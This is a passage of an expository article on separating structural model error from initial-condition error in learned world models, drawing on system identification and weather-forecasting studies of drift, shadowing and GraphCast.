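# Structural model error in learned world models and its effect on planning reliability

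## Initial-condition error and structural model error

A learned world model is fitted to data to predict how a system changes over time. Robots, game-playing programs and software agents built on language models use such models to compare the likely effects of different actions before taking one. The predictions can fail because the agent misjudged the present situation, or because the model has the wrong rule for how that situation changes. Weather forecasters have long faced the same two problems. In *Earth System Modeling, Data Assimilation and Predictability*, Kalnay, Mote and Da write that a skilful forecast requires both an accurate model of the atmosphere and accurate initial conditions, and they credit the gains of the past half-century to work on both.

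Planning is more complicated than weather forecasting because an agent's forecasts affect what happens next. The agent acts on them, and its actions determine which states it reaches and therefore which of the model's errors it encounters.

### The parts of a planning agent

The *state* is everything about a system at one moment that affects what happens next. For a block sliding across a floor, position and speed are enough. An *action* is anything the agent can do to the system, such as push it. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action or, if chance is involved, the probability of each possible next state. The agent often sees only part of the state, called its *observation*.

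A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the agent aims for a high total. A *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the reward of each later step in that total. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A *planner* uses the model to find good actions or a good policy, usually through *rollouts*, which are multi-step predictions where each predicted state is the input for the next. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the planner, the reward and the discount as separate from the world model. The separation is useful here because a bad decision can come from either a poor search or a poor model.

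In robotics, *DexLatentWorld* (2026) presents a model that predicts future hand and object positions from a 3D scene and a sequence of learned action codes. Its average error was 7.94 mm for the hand and 13.59 mm for the object. Setting the action codes to zero raised these errors to 53.17 mm and 43.43 mm, so the predictions depended on the actions. These figures measure total prediction error and do not separate initial-condition error from structural model error.

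*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. Its policy improved inside the model's rollouts, without any interaction with the game. The survey *World Models* (2026) classes this as background planning, in which the agent plans during training and afterwards acts without a search.

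*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a world model for language agents that predicts the next observation in seven domains, including web pages, Android phones and desktop operating systems. When the agent taps a button, for example, the model generates the screen that should follow. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a simple planner for such agents, in which the world model predicts the outcome of each candidate action, a second model scores the outcomes, and the agent executes the action with the best score.

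### A block that slows down

Suppose a block starts at 1 m/s and friction slows it by 0.1 m/s every second. A robot arm has to catch it after four seconds, and the planner uses a model without friction. The model predicts that the block will have travelled 4 m, but it has travelled only 3.2 m, so the gripper closes 0.8 m past the block and misses it.

If the planner instead has a correct model, including friction, but starts its forecast from an incorrect speed of 1.05 m/s, the forecast has *initial-condition error*, a difference between its starting state and the system's actual state.

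| Time | True position | Error with no friction in the model | Error with starting speed 0.05 m/s too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.95 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 2 s | 1.80 m | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| 3 s | 2.55 m | 0.45 m | 0.15 m |
| 4 s | 3.20 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m |

The missing friction produces a position error of 0.05t² and the wrong speed an error of 0.05t, so after one second the two errors are the same size and the block's position at that moment cannot be used to tell them apart. After that, the friction error grows faster. Growth rate is a poor test in general, though, because in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a tiny initial-condition error grows exponentially for a time and can exceed an error in the dynamics.

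Restarting the forecast works better. Let the agent read off the block's exact position and speed every second and predict only the next second. The starting-speed error disappears. The frictionless model overshoots by 0.05 m in the first second, by 0.05 m in the next, and so on for as long as the block moves, always in the same direction. An agent that replans, which means that it executes only the first part of its plan, observes the new state and plans again, gets some benefit from this. Its four one-second misses add up to 0.2 m, where the single long forecast was out by 0.8 m. But each miss is as large as the one before. (Forecasters sum such misses into a quantity called drift, and they use a related test, shadowing, to ask how long a model trajectory can stay close to the observed path.)

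Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, give a simple example of the same pattern. The true system adds a constant C at every step, and the model omits it. A prediction that starts from the latest measurement is off by C, while a simulation that runs for t steps without measurements is off by Ct. The block's speed follows this pattern, with C equal to −0.1 m/s.

Real agents, however, do not observe the exact state. Each restart introduces a new measurement error, and errors of varying sign can mask a small, steady model error.

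### A wrong equation and a wrong number

*Dynamics error* is any difference between the next state the model predicts and the true one when both start from the same exact state and action. Restarting from the exact state isolates this error but does not show its cause. Suppose the model does have a friction term, but the modeller fitted it to a few noisy measurements and got 0.08 m/s² when the true value is 0.1 m/s². The forecast now overshoots by 0.01 m after one second and 0.16 m after four, and this error too returns at every restart. The wrong friction value is a *parameter error*, since the equation itself is correct. The resulting prediction error is *estimation error* because it comes from limited and noisy data, and more measurements would shrink it. The frictionless model has no friction value to correct, so its error is *structural model error*, the part of dynamics error that no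 setting of the parameters can remove.

System identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of systems from measurements, makes the split precise. The *model class* is the set of all models that one can get by varying the parameters. Schoukens and Ljung ask whether the true system lies in that set. If it does, the fitted parameters normally approach the true ones as data accumulate. If it does not, they approach the best values available in the class. Write F for the true dynamics, M(θ) for the model with parameters θ, θ̂ for the fitted parameters and θ* for the values that the fit would reach with unlimited data. Then:

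F − M(θ̂) = [F − M(θ*)] + [M(θ*) − M(θ̂)]

The bracket F − M(θ*) is structural error, and it survives an infinite supply of perfect data. The bracket M(θ*) − M(θ̂) is estimation error, which Schoukens and Ljung call random model error. (A network whose training stopped too early also has badly set parameters, but some better setting exists, so this shortfall is not structural either.)

In their measurements on an electronic circuit that mimics a mass on a stiffening spring, noise was well below 1% of the signal. The best linear model had an error of 12%, nearly all of it structural. A model with polynomial terms up to the third degree reduced the error to 0.49%.

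Under this definition, θ* depends on the training data. Suppose we give the frictionless model one adjustable number, k, so that it predicts the speed one second from now as k times the present speed. A block that slows from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s in that second requires k = 0.9, while one that slows from 0.5 m/s to 0.4 m/s requires k = 0.8. No single k fits both, so the fitted value depends on whether the training slides were mostly fast or mostly slow. More data of the same kind therefore cannot remove a structural error, though different data can shift it to other conditions. For this reason, Schoukens and Ljung advise engineers to run experiments that resemble the model's intended use. *Sequential Bayesian parameter-state estimation in dynamical systems with noisy and incomplete observations* (2025) also notes that the notion of true parameter values no longer applies when the model form is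 wrong.

### What structure means for a neural network

A large neural network can still have structural model error. With enough units it can approximate almost any function, but only a function of its inputs. Its structure includes the choice of those inputs, the time between them and the form of the output, as well as the arrangement of its layers.

Missing variables are one source of structural error. Suppose half the training slides took place on tile, where the block loses 0.1 m/s each second, and half on carpet, where it loses 0.3 m/s, but the network receives only position and speed. If it gives a single prediction and training minimises squared error, it will learn to predict a slowdown of about 0.2 m/s each second, which is wrong on both surfaces. The effects of hidden variables also do not reliably average out. In an example from Schoukens and Ljung, the output is (u + w)², where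 u is a known input and w an unknown one. The unknown input contributes w² + 2wu, which does not average to zero and which changes with u.

A state can also leave out necessary history. One camera frame shows where the block is but not how fast it is moving, and no amount of training on single frames will fix this. In software, deleting a file can change the computer's state without producing any informative output, as *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out. A model can still account for the deletion if it conditions on the whole interaction, but not if it receives only the latest screen.

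The time step also matters. With steps of one second, the textbook rule "new position = old position + speed × time" mispredicts the block's position by 0.05 m even if the friction value is right, because the block slows down within the step. A network fitted directly to one-second data can learn to correct for that error. But it cannot recover an event inside the step that the data never recorded, such as a half-second push when the log holds one number per second. Schoukens and Ljung fitted models to the oscillator circuit at a range of sampling rates. The error fell steeply as the rate rose, until it reached a floor that a more complex model did not lower.

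A model's architecture also limits how closely it can match the true dynamics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls a model class misspecified when even its best member has a positive KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) from the true dynamics. The paper's example is a scene with a television flickering at random in the background and a class of small models that each predict only a single next state. No model in the class can represent the flicker, and training one to match every pixel may distort how it models the predictable part of the scene.

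Chu and colleagues make the same distinction for current systems. They argue that some systematic failures come from a model class that is too narrow, and that gradient steps may not repair these failures because they mostly adjust parameters. A larger network with more inputs turns some structural error into estimation error, which data can reduce, though a larger network usually needs more data.

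### The same symptom from a gap in the data

If the network in the two-floor example did receive the floor covering as an input, but trained only on slides on tile, it might well predict the same slow loss of speed on carpet. A steady overshoot would then return at each restart, just as it would with a structural error. But the network could represent motion on carpet, so a modest number of training slides on carpet might correct the error. If the floor covering were not an input, those same slides would only shift the average that the network predicts for both floors.

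It is often impossible to tell from a single failure which kind of dynamics error caused it. In an example from *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), a planner's model predicted that a block had landed in the wrong place, so the next action continued moving other blocks towards the target. According to the paper, such errors are harder to rule out where data are scarce, but it is unclear from this failure alone whether more data would have prevented it.

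A result by Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, puts the difficulty in a formula. They bound how much more the learned policy can cost, in total discounted cost, than any rival policy:

extra cost ≤ planning error + ½ (c₁ + c₂) × H × (modelling error + generalisation error)

Modelling error is the average one-step error of the best model in the class, measured over the training distribution, so it corresponds to structural error. Generalisation error is the error added by limited data, and it typically falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of observed transitions. The factor c₁ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the learned policy visits a state and action to how often they appear in the training distribution. The factor c₂ is the same quantity for the rival policy. H grows roughly with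 the square of the effective horizon.

Generalisation error and modelling error enter only as a sum, so poor results are not enough to tell which one is responsible. A gap in the data makes c₁ large, and c₁ multiplies both errors. More data from the original source reduces generalisation error. Data from the states that the learned policy visits reduces c₁, and Ross and Bagnell's method draws about half of its new samples by running the current policy. The only remedies for modelling error are a better model class or a change in the data that moves the error to where it does less harm.

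### Three questions and five views

We can compute the error in the block example because the true friction is given. A deployed agent has only its observations and its model. Its designers need to know whether, without the true dynamics, they can measure structural error separately from other errors, bound it in the states the planner will reach, including states absent from the data, and correct it. In 2019, Schoukens and Ljung regarded reliable uncertainty bounds under structural error as the major unsolved issue of their field. In one of their examples, a wing in a wind tunnel, the standard calculation understated the observed spread of the fitted model by a factor of about three.

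The urgency of these questions depends on how much a wrong rule of change harms planning, and there are at least five views on this. The first is that even a slightly wrong model can produce misleading probabilities, however carefully the forecaster allows for uncertainty about the starting state. The second is that small errors are tolerable in short plans, because one-step errors have little time to compound before the agent observes the state again. The third, more pessimistic view is that planning tends to favour plans that rely on the model's mistakes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent may exploit these mistakes for high reward and fail catastrophically. The fourth is that only decision-relevant errors matter. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) supports this view with a case where errors in one important variable caused planning failures that the model's total error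 did not show. The fifth is that more data and larger models will remove the problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives this some support by claiming that, for a fixed architecture and computing budget, the diversity of the training data limits how well a system generalises.

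## How weather forecasters tell the two errors apart

Judging between these five views requires telling a wrong rule of change apart from a wrong starting state. Weather forecasters have decades of practice at this, because they issue forecasts every day and can check them within days. They never observe the true state of the whole atmosphere, so they use an *analysis*, an estimate of that state that combines recent observations with a short forecast from the model. Forecasters start each forecast from one analysis and usually score it against later ones.

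### Running a model against itself

In a *perfect-model experiment*, the forecaster runs the model twice from slightly different states and treats one run as the truth. Both runs follow the same equations, so the gap between them comes from initial-condition error alone. When the same model forecasts the real weather, its error also includes the effect of wrong dynamics. The difference between how fast this forecast error grows and how fast the gap between the two runs grows is therefore a rough measure of dynamics error.

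In the sliding block example, suppose the model has no friction and also starts the block at 1.05 m/s when the true speed is 1 m/s. After four seconds, the forecast is 1 m too far along. Two runs of the frictionless model, one from each speed, are only 0.2 m apart, so the other 0.8 m is due to the missing friction.

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, made this comparison for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) without any extra model runs. Every day the Centre issued forecasts for one to ten days ahead, so each date had an analysis and ten forecasts made on different earlier days. Today's analysis and yesterday's forecast for today are two similar states, and the Centre had already run the model forward from both. Lorenz therefore compared the one-day and two-day forecasts for tomorrow, the two-day and three-day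 forecasts for the day after, and so on. He did this for 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly 5.5 km up.

The smallest average difference between two forecasts was 25 m, and it took about 3.5 days to double. Larger differences grew more slowly and levelled off near 110 m, where two forecasts have no more in common than two random winter days. Lorenz fitted this growth with the equation

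dE/dt = aE − bE²

where E is the size of the difference. The first term makes small errors grow exponentially, and the second stops the growth as E becomes large. The fit gave a doubling time of 2.40 days for very small errors. The errors of the real forecasts grew roughly twice as fast as differences of the same size between two forecasts.

Lorenz removed some of that excess simply by rescaling the forecasts so that their averages and variability matched those of the analyses. In the Northern Hemisphere, where observations are denser, he found that cutting the growth of the real errors by 25% would have removed the remaining excess. From this, he estimated that better dynamics could make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, even if one-day forecasts did not improve, and that halving the one-day error would add another two days.

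The method is weak because it takes the growth rate of small errors from the model being tested. If the model lacks some fast-growing disturbance, its runs separate too slowly, and the forecaster attributes too much of the real error to the dynamics. Lorenz was aware of this and expected that more realistic models might show shorter doubling times. His own rescaling had already reduced the figure from 2.40 to 2.16 days. The comparison also gives only an average, so it does not show in which states the dynamics are wrong. Nor does it separate structural error from error that better parameter values would fix. Forecasters still use the method. *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)* (Magnusson, 2026) applies it to recent ECMWF forecasts and uses the error-growth equation to discuss machine-learning models.

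### Drift

Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Model error in weather forecasting*, took a more direct route, which is to restart the forecast again and again from the observed path. Their derivation begins with the error of a single forecast. Let x̃(t) be the observed path, x(t) a model trajectory and e(t) = x(t) − x̃(t) the error. The model gives a rate of change G(x) for every state x. On the observed path it gives G(x̃), while the path actually changes at the rate dx̃/dt. The difference between them,

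Gₑ(x̃) = G(x̃) − dx̃/dt

is the *tendency error*. It is the continuous-time version of the one-step error, and a perfect model has none. The forecast error then changes at the rate

de/dt = [G(x̃ + e) − G(x̃)] + Gₑ(x̃)

The bracket is the rate at which the model itself moves two nearby states apart, and would be there even if the model were perfect. As long as e is small, the bracket is close to J·e, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of G. Adding up the changes from time 0 to time τ gives

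e(τ) ≈ M(τ)e(0) + d(τ)

Here M(τ) is a matrix that carries the initial error forward, stretching it in some directions and shrinking it in others. The vector d(τ) is the *drift*, the sum of the tendency errors along the observed path. To estimate it, a forecaster starts a short forecast from an analysis, subtracts the next analysis from the result, restarts from there and repeats, then adds up these short-forecast errors as vectors. Each restart puts the model back on the observed path, so an error in the starting state has little time to grow.

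The formula is accurate only for short times because it leaves out how a model error evolves after it arises. An exact solution of the linear equation would carry each tendency error forward to time τ, just as M carries the initial error. In the block example, each one-second forecast ends 0.1 m/s too fast, and in a single long forecast that excess speed keeps adding distance. This is why the one-second misses added up to only 0.2 m while the single four-second forecast was 0.8 m out. Orrell and colleagues dealt with this later growth separately.

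### Why half the drift limits shadowing

A model trajectory *shadows* the observed path if it stays within a chosen radius r of that path for a given time. The forecaster can pick any starting state within r of the observed one, and a well-chosen initial error can offset part of the drift.

Along a single direction, the drift has size d and M multiplies an initial error by σ. The best starting point is −r, on the side away from the drift. The model turns this into −σr, and the drift moves it to d − σr. For the trajectory to end within the radius, r must be at least d/(1 + σ). If errors neither grow nor shrink, σ is 1 and the smallest possible radius is d/2, with the trajectory starting d/2 behind the observed path and ending d/2 ahead of it.

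The atmosphere can vary in a very large number of directions, each with its own σ. In the full formula, the squared shadowing radius is the sum, over all directions, of the squared drift in that direction divided by (1 + σ)². Orrell and colleagues assume that the drift favours no particular direction and that the model does not expand volumes of states overall, so the product of the σ's is at most 1. The expected sum is then smallest when every σ is 1. This gives the *shadow-drift law*, under which the shadowing radius is, on average, at least about half the drift.

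The value is approximate because this minimum is only local. If a few directions shrink very strongly while all the others grow, the formula allows a smaller radius. This does not happen over short times, when every σ is close to 1. The law also requires errors small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and a measure of distance that covers all the model's variables. If the measure left some out, a trajectory could match the measured variables while distorting the rest.

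Orrell and colleagues first tested the law on a small artificial system in which eight slow variables interact with 32 fast ones. Their model replaced the fast variables with a constant, so its error was structural in the strict sense. With a radius of 0.3, the longest-lasting model trajectories they could find typically stayed close to the true system for about 0.34 time units, and the drift averaged 1.74 times the radius, below the limit of 2. When they replaced the constant with a term that varied with the state, the model could shadow the system for much longer. Across all their settings, the ratio of drift to radius never exceeded 2 by more than about 5%.

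Searching for shadowing trajectories is harder in larger systems. *Shadowing the rotating annulus. Part I* (2019) describes a search in a model of a laboratory fluid experiment, using the same model to represent the truth. The shadowing times it found were close to the times at which trajectories visibly left the observations. The work was submitted to a journal in 2010 but was not accepted.

### The drift of real weather models

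The first test on weather models compared two coarse versions of the ECMWF model, T42 and T63, with a finer version, TL159, which served as the truth. The true path was therefore known, as it never is for the atmosphere. Orrell and colleagues measured errors in energy units, which combine differences in wind and temperature north of 30°N, and summed the errors of 12-hour forecasts. Each restart added a spurious error of about 20 units because a fine-grid state does not fit exactly onto a coarse grid, so they subtracted 60 units from the 48-hour totals for the extra restarts.

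| Energy units, over 48 hours | T42 | T63 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 156 | 99 |
| Smallest shadowing radius under the law | 78 | 50 |
| Smallest radius found by search | 114 | 82 |
| Tolerance | 45 | 45 |

The tolerance is roughly the size of the changes that ECMWF makes to its starting states to represent uncertainty about them. To search for a shadowing trajectory, Orrell and colleagues adjusted the starting state fifty times, each time in the direction that most reduced the error at 48 hours. Neither model's search found a trajectory with a radius below the law's minimum, and both ended far outside the tolerance. The team concluded that the two models stop shadowing the finer one after about a day. A better search might have found closer trajectories, so the agreement supports the law without proving it. A second way of correcting for the spurious errors gave minimum radii of 84 and 57,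 which changes little.

Changing the starting state did not cancel the model error in any of 50 T42 forecasts. A practical danger of an initial-state ensemble is that all its members share the same wrong dynamics, so they can move away from the truth together while their spread remains small. The error here is probably mostly structural, because no parameter setting gives a coarse grid the detail of a fine one. Retuning the coarse models might still have removed some of the error.

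For the operational model of the time, TL319, the analyses had to serve as the truth. The drift followed the forecast error closely for three days. The length of the short forecasts made little difference, which suggests that the spurious restart error was absent. The average error over 24 hours was 315 units, and the errors of consecutive days were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.081. Vectors at right angles add up like the steps of a random walk, so the drift grew roughly as the square root of time. The formula Orrell and colleagues derived from these two numbers gives a drift of about 574 units after three days. If all the daily errors had pointed the same way, as the block's do, the total would have been 945. Such an error is also hard to remove because it has no steady direction. Subtracting the predictable part of the previous day's error improved one-day forecasts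 by only 0.33%.

Over six hours the drift averaged 138 units. Half of that, 69, exceeds the tolerance of 45, and Orrell and colleagues estimated that the operational model could shadow the analyses for only about four hours. To account for the forecast error that the drift did not explain, they assumed that each six-hour error doubles every 2.5 days. The drift and this growth together fitted the observed errors well, and became comparable in size after about five days. Orrell and colleagues offered this only as a consistency check, but if it is roughly right, wrong dynamics were the main source of error for the first three days, and much of the later error that looked like chaotic growth began as model error.

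### The case that the starting state matters more

Other meteorologists have reached the opposite conclusion. In three studies from 1988 to 1999, forecast skill depended more on the starting state than on the choice of model, for some measures and periods. Orrell and colleagues cite these studies but reply that agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right, since both could be wrong in similar ways.

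More recently, Craig and Selz reported how many days pass before the forecast error reaches half its maximum energy, in workshop slides titled *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*. This takes 7 days in ECMWF forecasts, 8.5 days in perfect-model runs that start with errors of today's size, and about 13 days when the starting errors are very small. On these numbers, perfect dynamics would gain forecasters one or two days, and much smaller starting errors would gain them four or five more.

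These figures have the same weakness as every perfect-model experiment, because they depend on how fast errors grow in the model. They also depend on the assumed size of today's starting errors, which Craig and Selz took from an ECMWF ensemble. If real starting errors are smaller than the ensemble implies, the perfect-model time of 8.5 days is too short and the dynamics account for a larger share of the forecast error.

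The studies disagree partly because they concern different stages of a forecast. Orrell and colleagues looked at the first three days, while Craig and Selz measured how long a forecast takes to lose much of its value. Dynamics error can dominate early and still affect the second measure less than initial error does, because small initial errors have a week to grow exponentially. An agent that replans after a few steps is exposed mostly to errors from the early stage.

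How long the square-root growth dominates also depends on the variable measured. Orrell and colleagues found that it dominated for about a day when they looked only at the 500-millibar height, the variable Lorenz had used, compared with three days when they measured error in energy. Model errors at other levels of the atmosphere take time to affect the 500-millibar height. A forecaster who looks at only one variable therefore sees a small error that later grows, and sensitivity to the starting state produces the same pattern.

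### The analysis is partly a forecast

All the tests on real weather use analyses as the truth, but the analyses themselves depend on the model. Lorenz warned that where observations are sparse, the analysis is likely to be biased towards the preceding forecast, which makes the model's errors look too small. Errors in the analyses can also make the model's errors look too large, because they appear in the drift as if they were errors in the dynamics.

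Chance errors in the analyses are unlikely to explain all of the measured drift, though. If an analysis is too warm, the forecast that ends there looks too cold and the forecast that starts there is too warm. Chance errors would therefore tend to make the errors of consecutive short forecasts point in opposite directions, but Orrell and colleagues found a slightly positive average cosine between them. Systematic errors in the analyses could still have contributed.

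Judd, Reynolds and colleagues (2007), in *The Geometry of Model Error*, propose a systematic source of forecast error. A model that loses energy through friction and similar processes soon settles into a limited set of states, its *attracting manifold*, whatever state it starts from. An analysis often lies outside this set because it also has to fit the observations. The forecast then moves quickly back towards the manifold and away from the later analyses, so the error rises steeply at first and then flattens, much like the square-root curve. This would happen even if the model moved in exactly the right direction once it was on the manifold.

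Judd and colleagues tested this on the US Navy's weather model, over one week in October 2003. They started from 29 analyses, six hours apart, and repeatedly adjusted the states to reduce the mismatch between each state and the six-hour forecast from the one before. Forecasts from the original analyses did at first move towards these adjusted states. Forecasts from the adjusted states had much smaller errors when measured against the later adjusted states. This is partly because the procedure is designed to reduce that mismatch and does not force the adjusted states to stay near the observations. Even so, the remaining error grew at a nearly constant rate, and they concluded that the model's moving in the wrong direction mattered more in this case than its sensitivity to the starting state.

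A four-hour shadowing time may therefore depend as much on how forecasters turn observations into model states as on the equations that advance those states. Judd and colleagues regard that conversion as part of the model and warn that its errors may be impossible to separate from those of the dynamics.

### When no model trajectory fits the observations

A deeper difficulty would remain even if the observations had no systematic errors. Judd and Smith (2001) showed in *Indistinguishable states I* that noisy observations cannot determine the exact state of a chaotic system, even with a perfect model. They always leave a set of states that nobody can tell apart from the true one. In the sequel, *Indistinguishable states II*, Judd and Smith (2004) found that this set is almost always empty when the model is wrong. When it is empty, no trajectory of the model is consistent with an endless series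 of observations.

In their argument, each observation is the true state plus random noise, so for any model trajectory one can calculate the probability that the noise hides its distance from the truth. The total probability is a product with one factor for each observation, and each factor is below 1 wherever the two states differ. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and a trajectory that has to fit without any allowance for model error, a gap of size b contributes the factor exp(−b²/4s²). If the gap is always a tenth of s, the factor is about 0.9975, so one observation is almost no evidence against the trajectory, but after 4,000 observations the total probability is about 1 in 22,000. Over an infinite record it falls to zero unless the squared gaps add up to a finite total, so a trajectory can stay near the truth indefinitely and still be inconsistent with the data.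 A chaotic model with the wrong dynamics almost never keeps that total finite, because its long-run behaviour differs from that of the system.

This result applies to infinite records. Over a few days some trajectories may well fit, and the shadowing time measures how long they do. The result covers wrong parameter values as well as structural error, since Judd and Smith count both as model imperfection.

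What they propose in place of trajectories is the *pseudo-orbit*, a sequence of model states with a small jump at each step:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + wₜ

where f is the model's one-step forecast and wₜ the jump that makes up for its error. Some pseudo-orbits always fit the observations. Judd and Smith give two examples based on the Ikeda map, a simple chaotic system with two variables. In one, the model replaces the sines and cosines with short polynomials. It predicts well across most of the map but is off by up to 0.15 in a few regions, so a single average error would misrepresent it almost everywhere. (A method that McSharry and Smith (2004), in *Consistent nonlinear dynamics*, propose addresses this by measuring how consistent a model is with the data at each location.) In the other, a second, hidden Ikeda map influences the first, and a model without it is wrong by around 2% at every step. Those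 errors do not average to zero, because the hidden variables do not.

Pseudo-orbits are also useful for estimating the present state. In *Pseudo-Orbit Data Assimilation. Part II*, Du and Smith (2014) tested them on the Ikeda map and an 18-variable chaotic system and got better results than with an ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method for combining forecasts and observations.

The two errors are hard to separate because initial-condition error is defined relative to the system's actual state, and a wrong model has no state that corresponds exactly to it. Forecasters can define a closest match, but a different starting state may give the best forecast.

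### GraphCast and the search for better starting states

That possibility is central to a recent result on learned weather models. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a *reanalysis*, in which ECMWF reconstructed decades of past weather with one consistent system. Vonich and Hakim (2026) asked in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* how good GraphCast's forecasts could be if they started from the best possible states.

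They ran GraphCast forward from the ERA5 state for a given date. Because the network is differentiable, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the forecast error, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce it. They first fitted two days of weather, then lengthened the period by three days at a time. For 732 starting times in 2020, they fitted the following 14 days. The weighted mean square error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they fitted 32 days, using more precise arithmetic. The forecasts from these states had statistically significant skill for 33 days and met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days.

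No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search for starting states used the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as evidence that such starting states exist, and against a long-standing view that the atmosphere is unpredictable beyond about two weeks.

In the error equation, the search chose e(0) to make e(τ) small. It can do this by correcting a real mistake in ERA5, which brings the starting state closer to the truth, or by introducing an error that the model later turns into the opposite of its own drift, so that M(τ)e(0) cancels d(τ). The forecast improves either way. Orrell and colleagues used the same kind of search to look for shadowing trajectories, and they adjusted the starting state only to offset the model's errors.

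One way to separate the two errors is to give the adjusted states to a different model. A real correction should help any good model, while an adjustment that cancels GraphCast's errors should help only models with similar errors. Vonich and Hakim tried this with Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different architecture. At four days, where Pangu-Weather gained most, its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts became worse. This larger sample does not support the inference they had drawn from an earlier study of a single heatwave, that model error was not a critical part of the adjustments. In that study, Pangu-Weather had gained about as much as GraphCast.

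The test is not clean enough to show that a third of the improvement came from better starting states. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two adjusted states and has no input for vertical wind or precipitation. It also runs on a finer grid, so Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate, and it has biases of its own. These differences probably make 21% an underestimate of the real correction. However, both networks learned from ERA5 and may have picked up some of the same faults, in which case part of the 21% also comes from compensating for those faults. The test does show that a large part of GraphCast's gain did not transfer, and that the 86% figure does not measure initial-condition error.

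Some independent evidence suggests that the adjustments corrected real errors in ERA5. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, the large-scale overturning of air in the tropics, and weather-balloon data suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to the ERA5 states cut forecast error by only 1–2% over 30 days, so nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to each date. Vonich and Hakim also repeated the search for twelve dates with MERRA-2, another reanalysis, and got similar gains, so GraphCast's training on ERA5 does not explain the result. Because this test also used GraphCast, it cannot show whether the adjustments corrected errors in the starting states or compensated for errors in the model.

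The adjustments found by the search might also work only because of quirks in the network, much as tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjustments had coherent physical patterns, that the forecasts had to match up to 56 states in a row, and that even ten times as many search steps did not lower the error much further. These points make it unlikely that the adjustments are meaningless noise. They are weaker evidence against compensation, because adjustments that offset the model's own errors can also be smooth and physically coherent if those errors are.

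### Learned models and the growth of tiny errors

The result's relevance to the atmosphere depends on how learned models treat very small errors. In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances grow fast in storm clouds, spread to larger scales and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. This is why many meteorologists think better observations cannot extend forecasts beyond a certain limit.

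Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six learned or partly learned models for this behaviour, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, in what was in effect a perfect-model experiment. Each model made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, with starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual amount. They used ICON as the reference, a physics-based model run on a 2.5 km grid, which is fine enough to represent large storm clouds directly.

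None of the six reproduced the growth in a physically consistent way. In some models the tiny differences did not grow rapidly at first, and there was no sign of a limit on predictability. In others they grew quickly because of numerical noise, and some of these models gave different results when run on a different type of processor. The models' size and architecture made little difference, so Selz and Craig think the likely cause is the analysis data used for training. If so, larger networks trained on the same data would have the same fault. The test covers a single starting date, but it compares models with very different designs.

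A perfect-model experiment with one of these networks could therefore badly overestimate how far ahead the weather is predictable. This is because, in the equation e(τ) ≈ M(τ)e(0) + d(τ), a learned model can have a small drift d(τ), and so forecast well from today's analyses, while its M(τ) is wrong for errors much smaller than those in its training data.

Selz and Craig published the first such result in 2023, for Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim later ran a similar test on GraphCast. Its errors also did not grow rapidly at first, although they later doubled about once a day. Vonich and Hakim argue that the lack of rapid early growth need not be a defect. Their forecasts match the real atmosphere for weeks, and they think the most natural explanation is that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

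The experiment does not establish that. The two-week limit concerns how precisely forecasters would have to know the starting state, and a search that already has the outcome does not test this. The experiment shows that GraphCast has trajectories that stay close to the ERA5 record for weeks. If tiny disturbances grow faster in the atmosphere than in GraphCast, such trajectories could exist in the model even though no achievable observations would let forecasters find them in advance. Selz and Craig's results do not prove that disturbances grow faster in the atmosphere, since their reference is itself a model, but they make GraphCast a poor tool for testing the two-week limit.

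Vonich and Hakim suggest running the adjusted states in a traditional physics-based model. If that model were also independent of the ECMWF system behind ERA5, it would share fewer of GraphCast's faults than Pangu-Weather does. If its forecasts also improved, that would be stronger evidence that the search had corrected the starting states.

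## The view that a slightly wrong model makes probabilities misleading

Forecasters cannot search for the best starting state in advance, so they run an initial-state ensemble, in which one model starts from many slightly different states and the share of runs that reach an outcome serves as its probability. The central claim of Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, is that even the slightest structural error in the dynamics of a nonlinear model compromises its ability to give probabilities good enough to act on. (In a nonlinear model, doubling a change in the state does not always double its effect.) They call this the *hawkmoth effect*, a name Erica Thompson introduced by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones.

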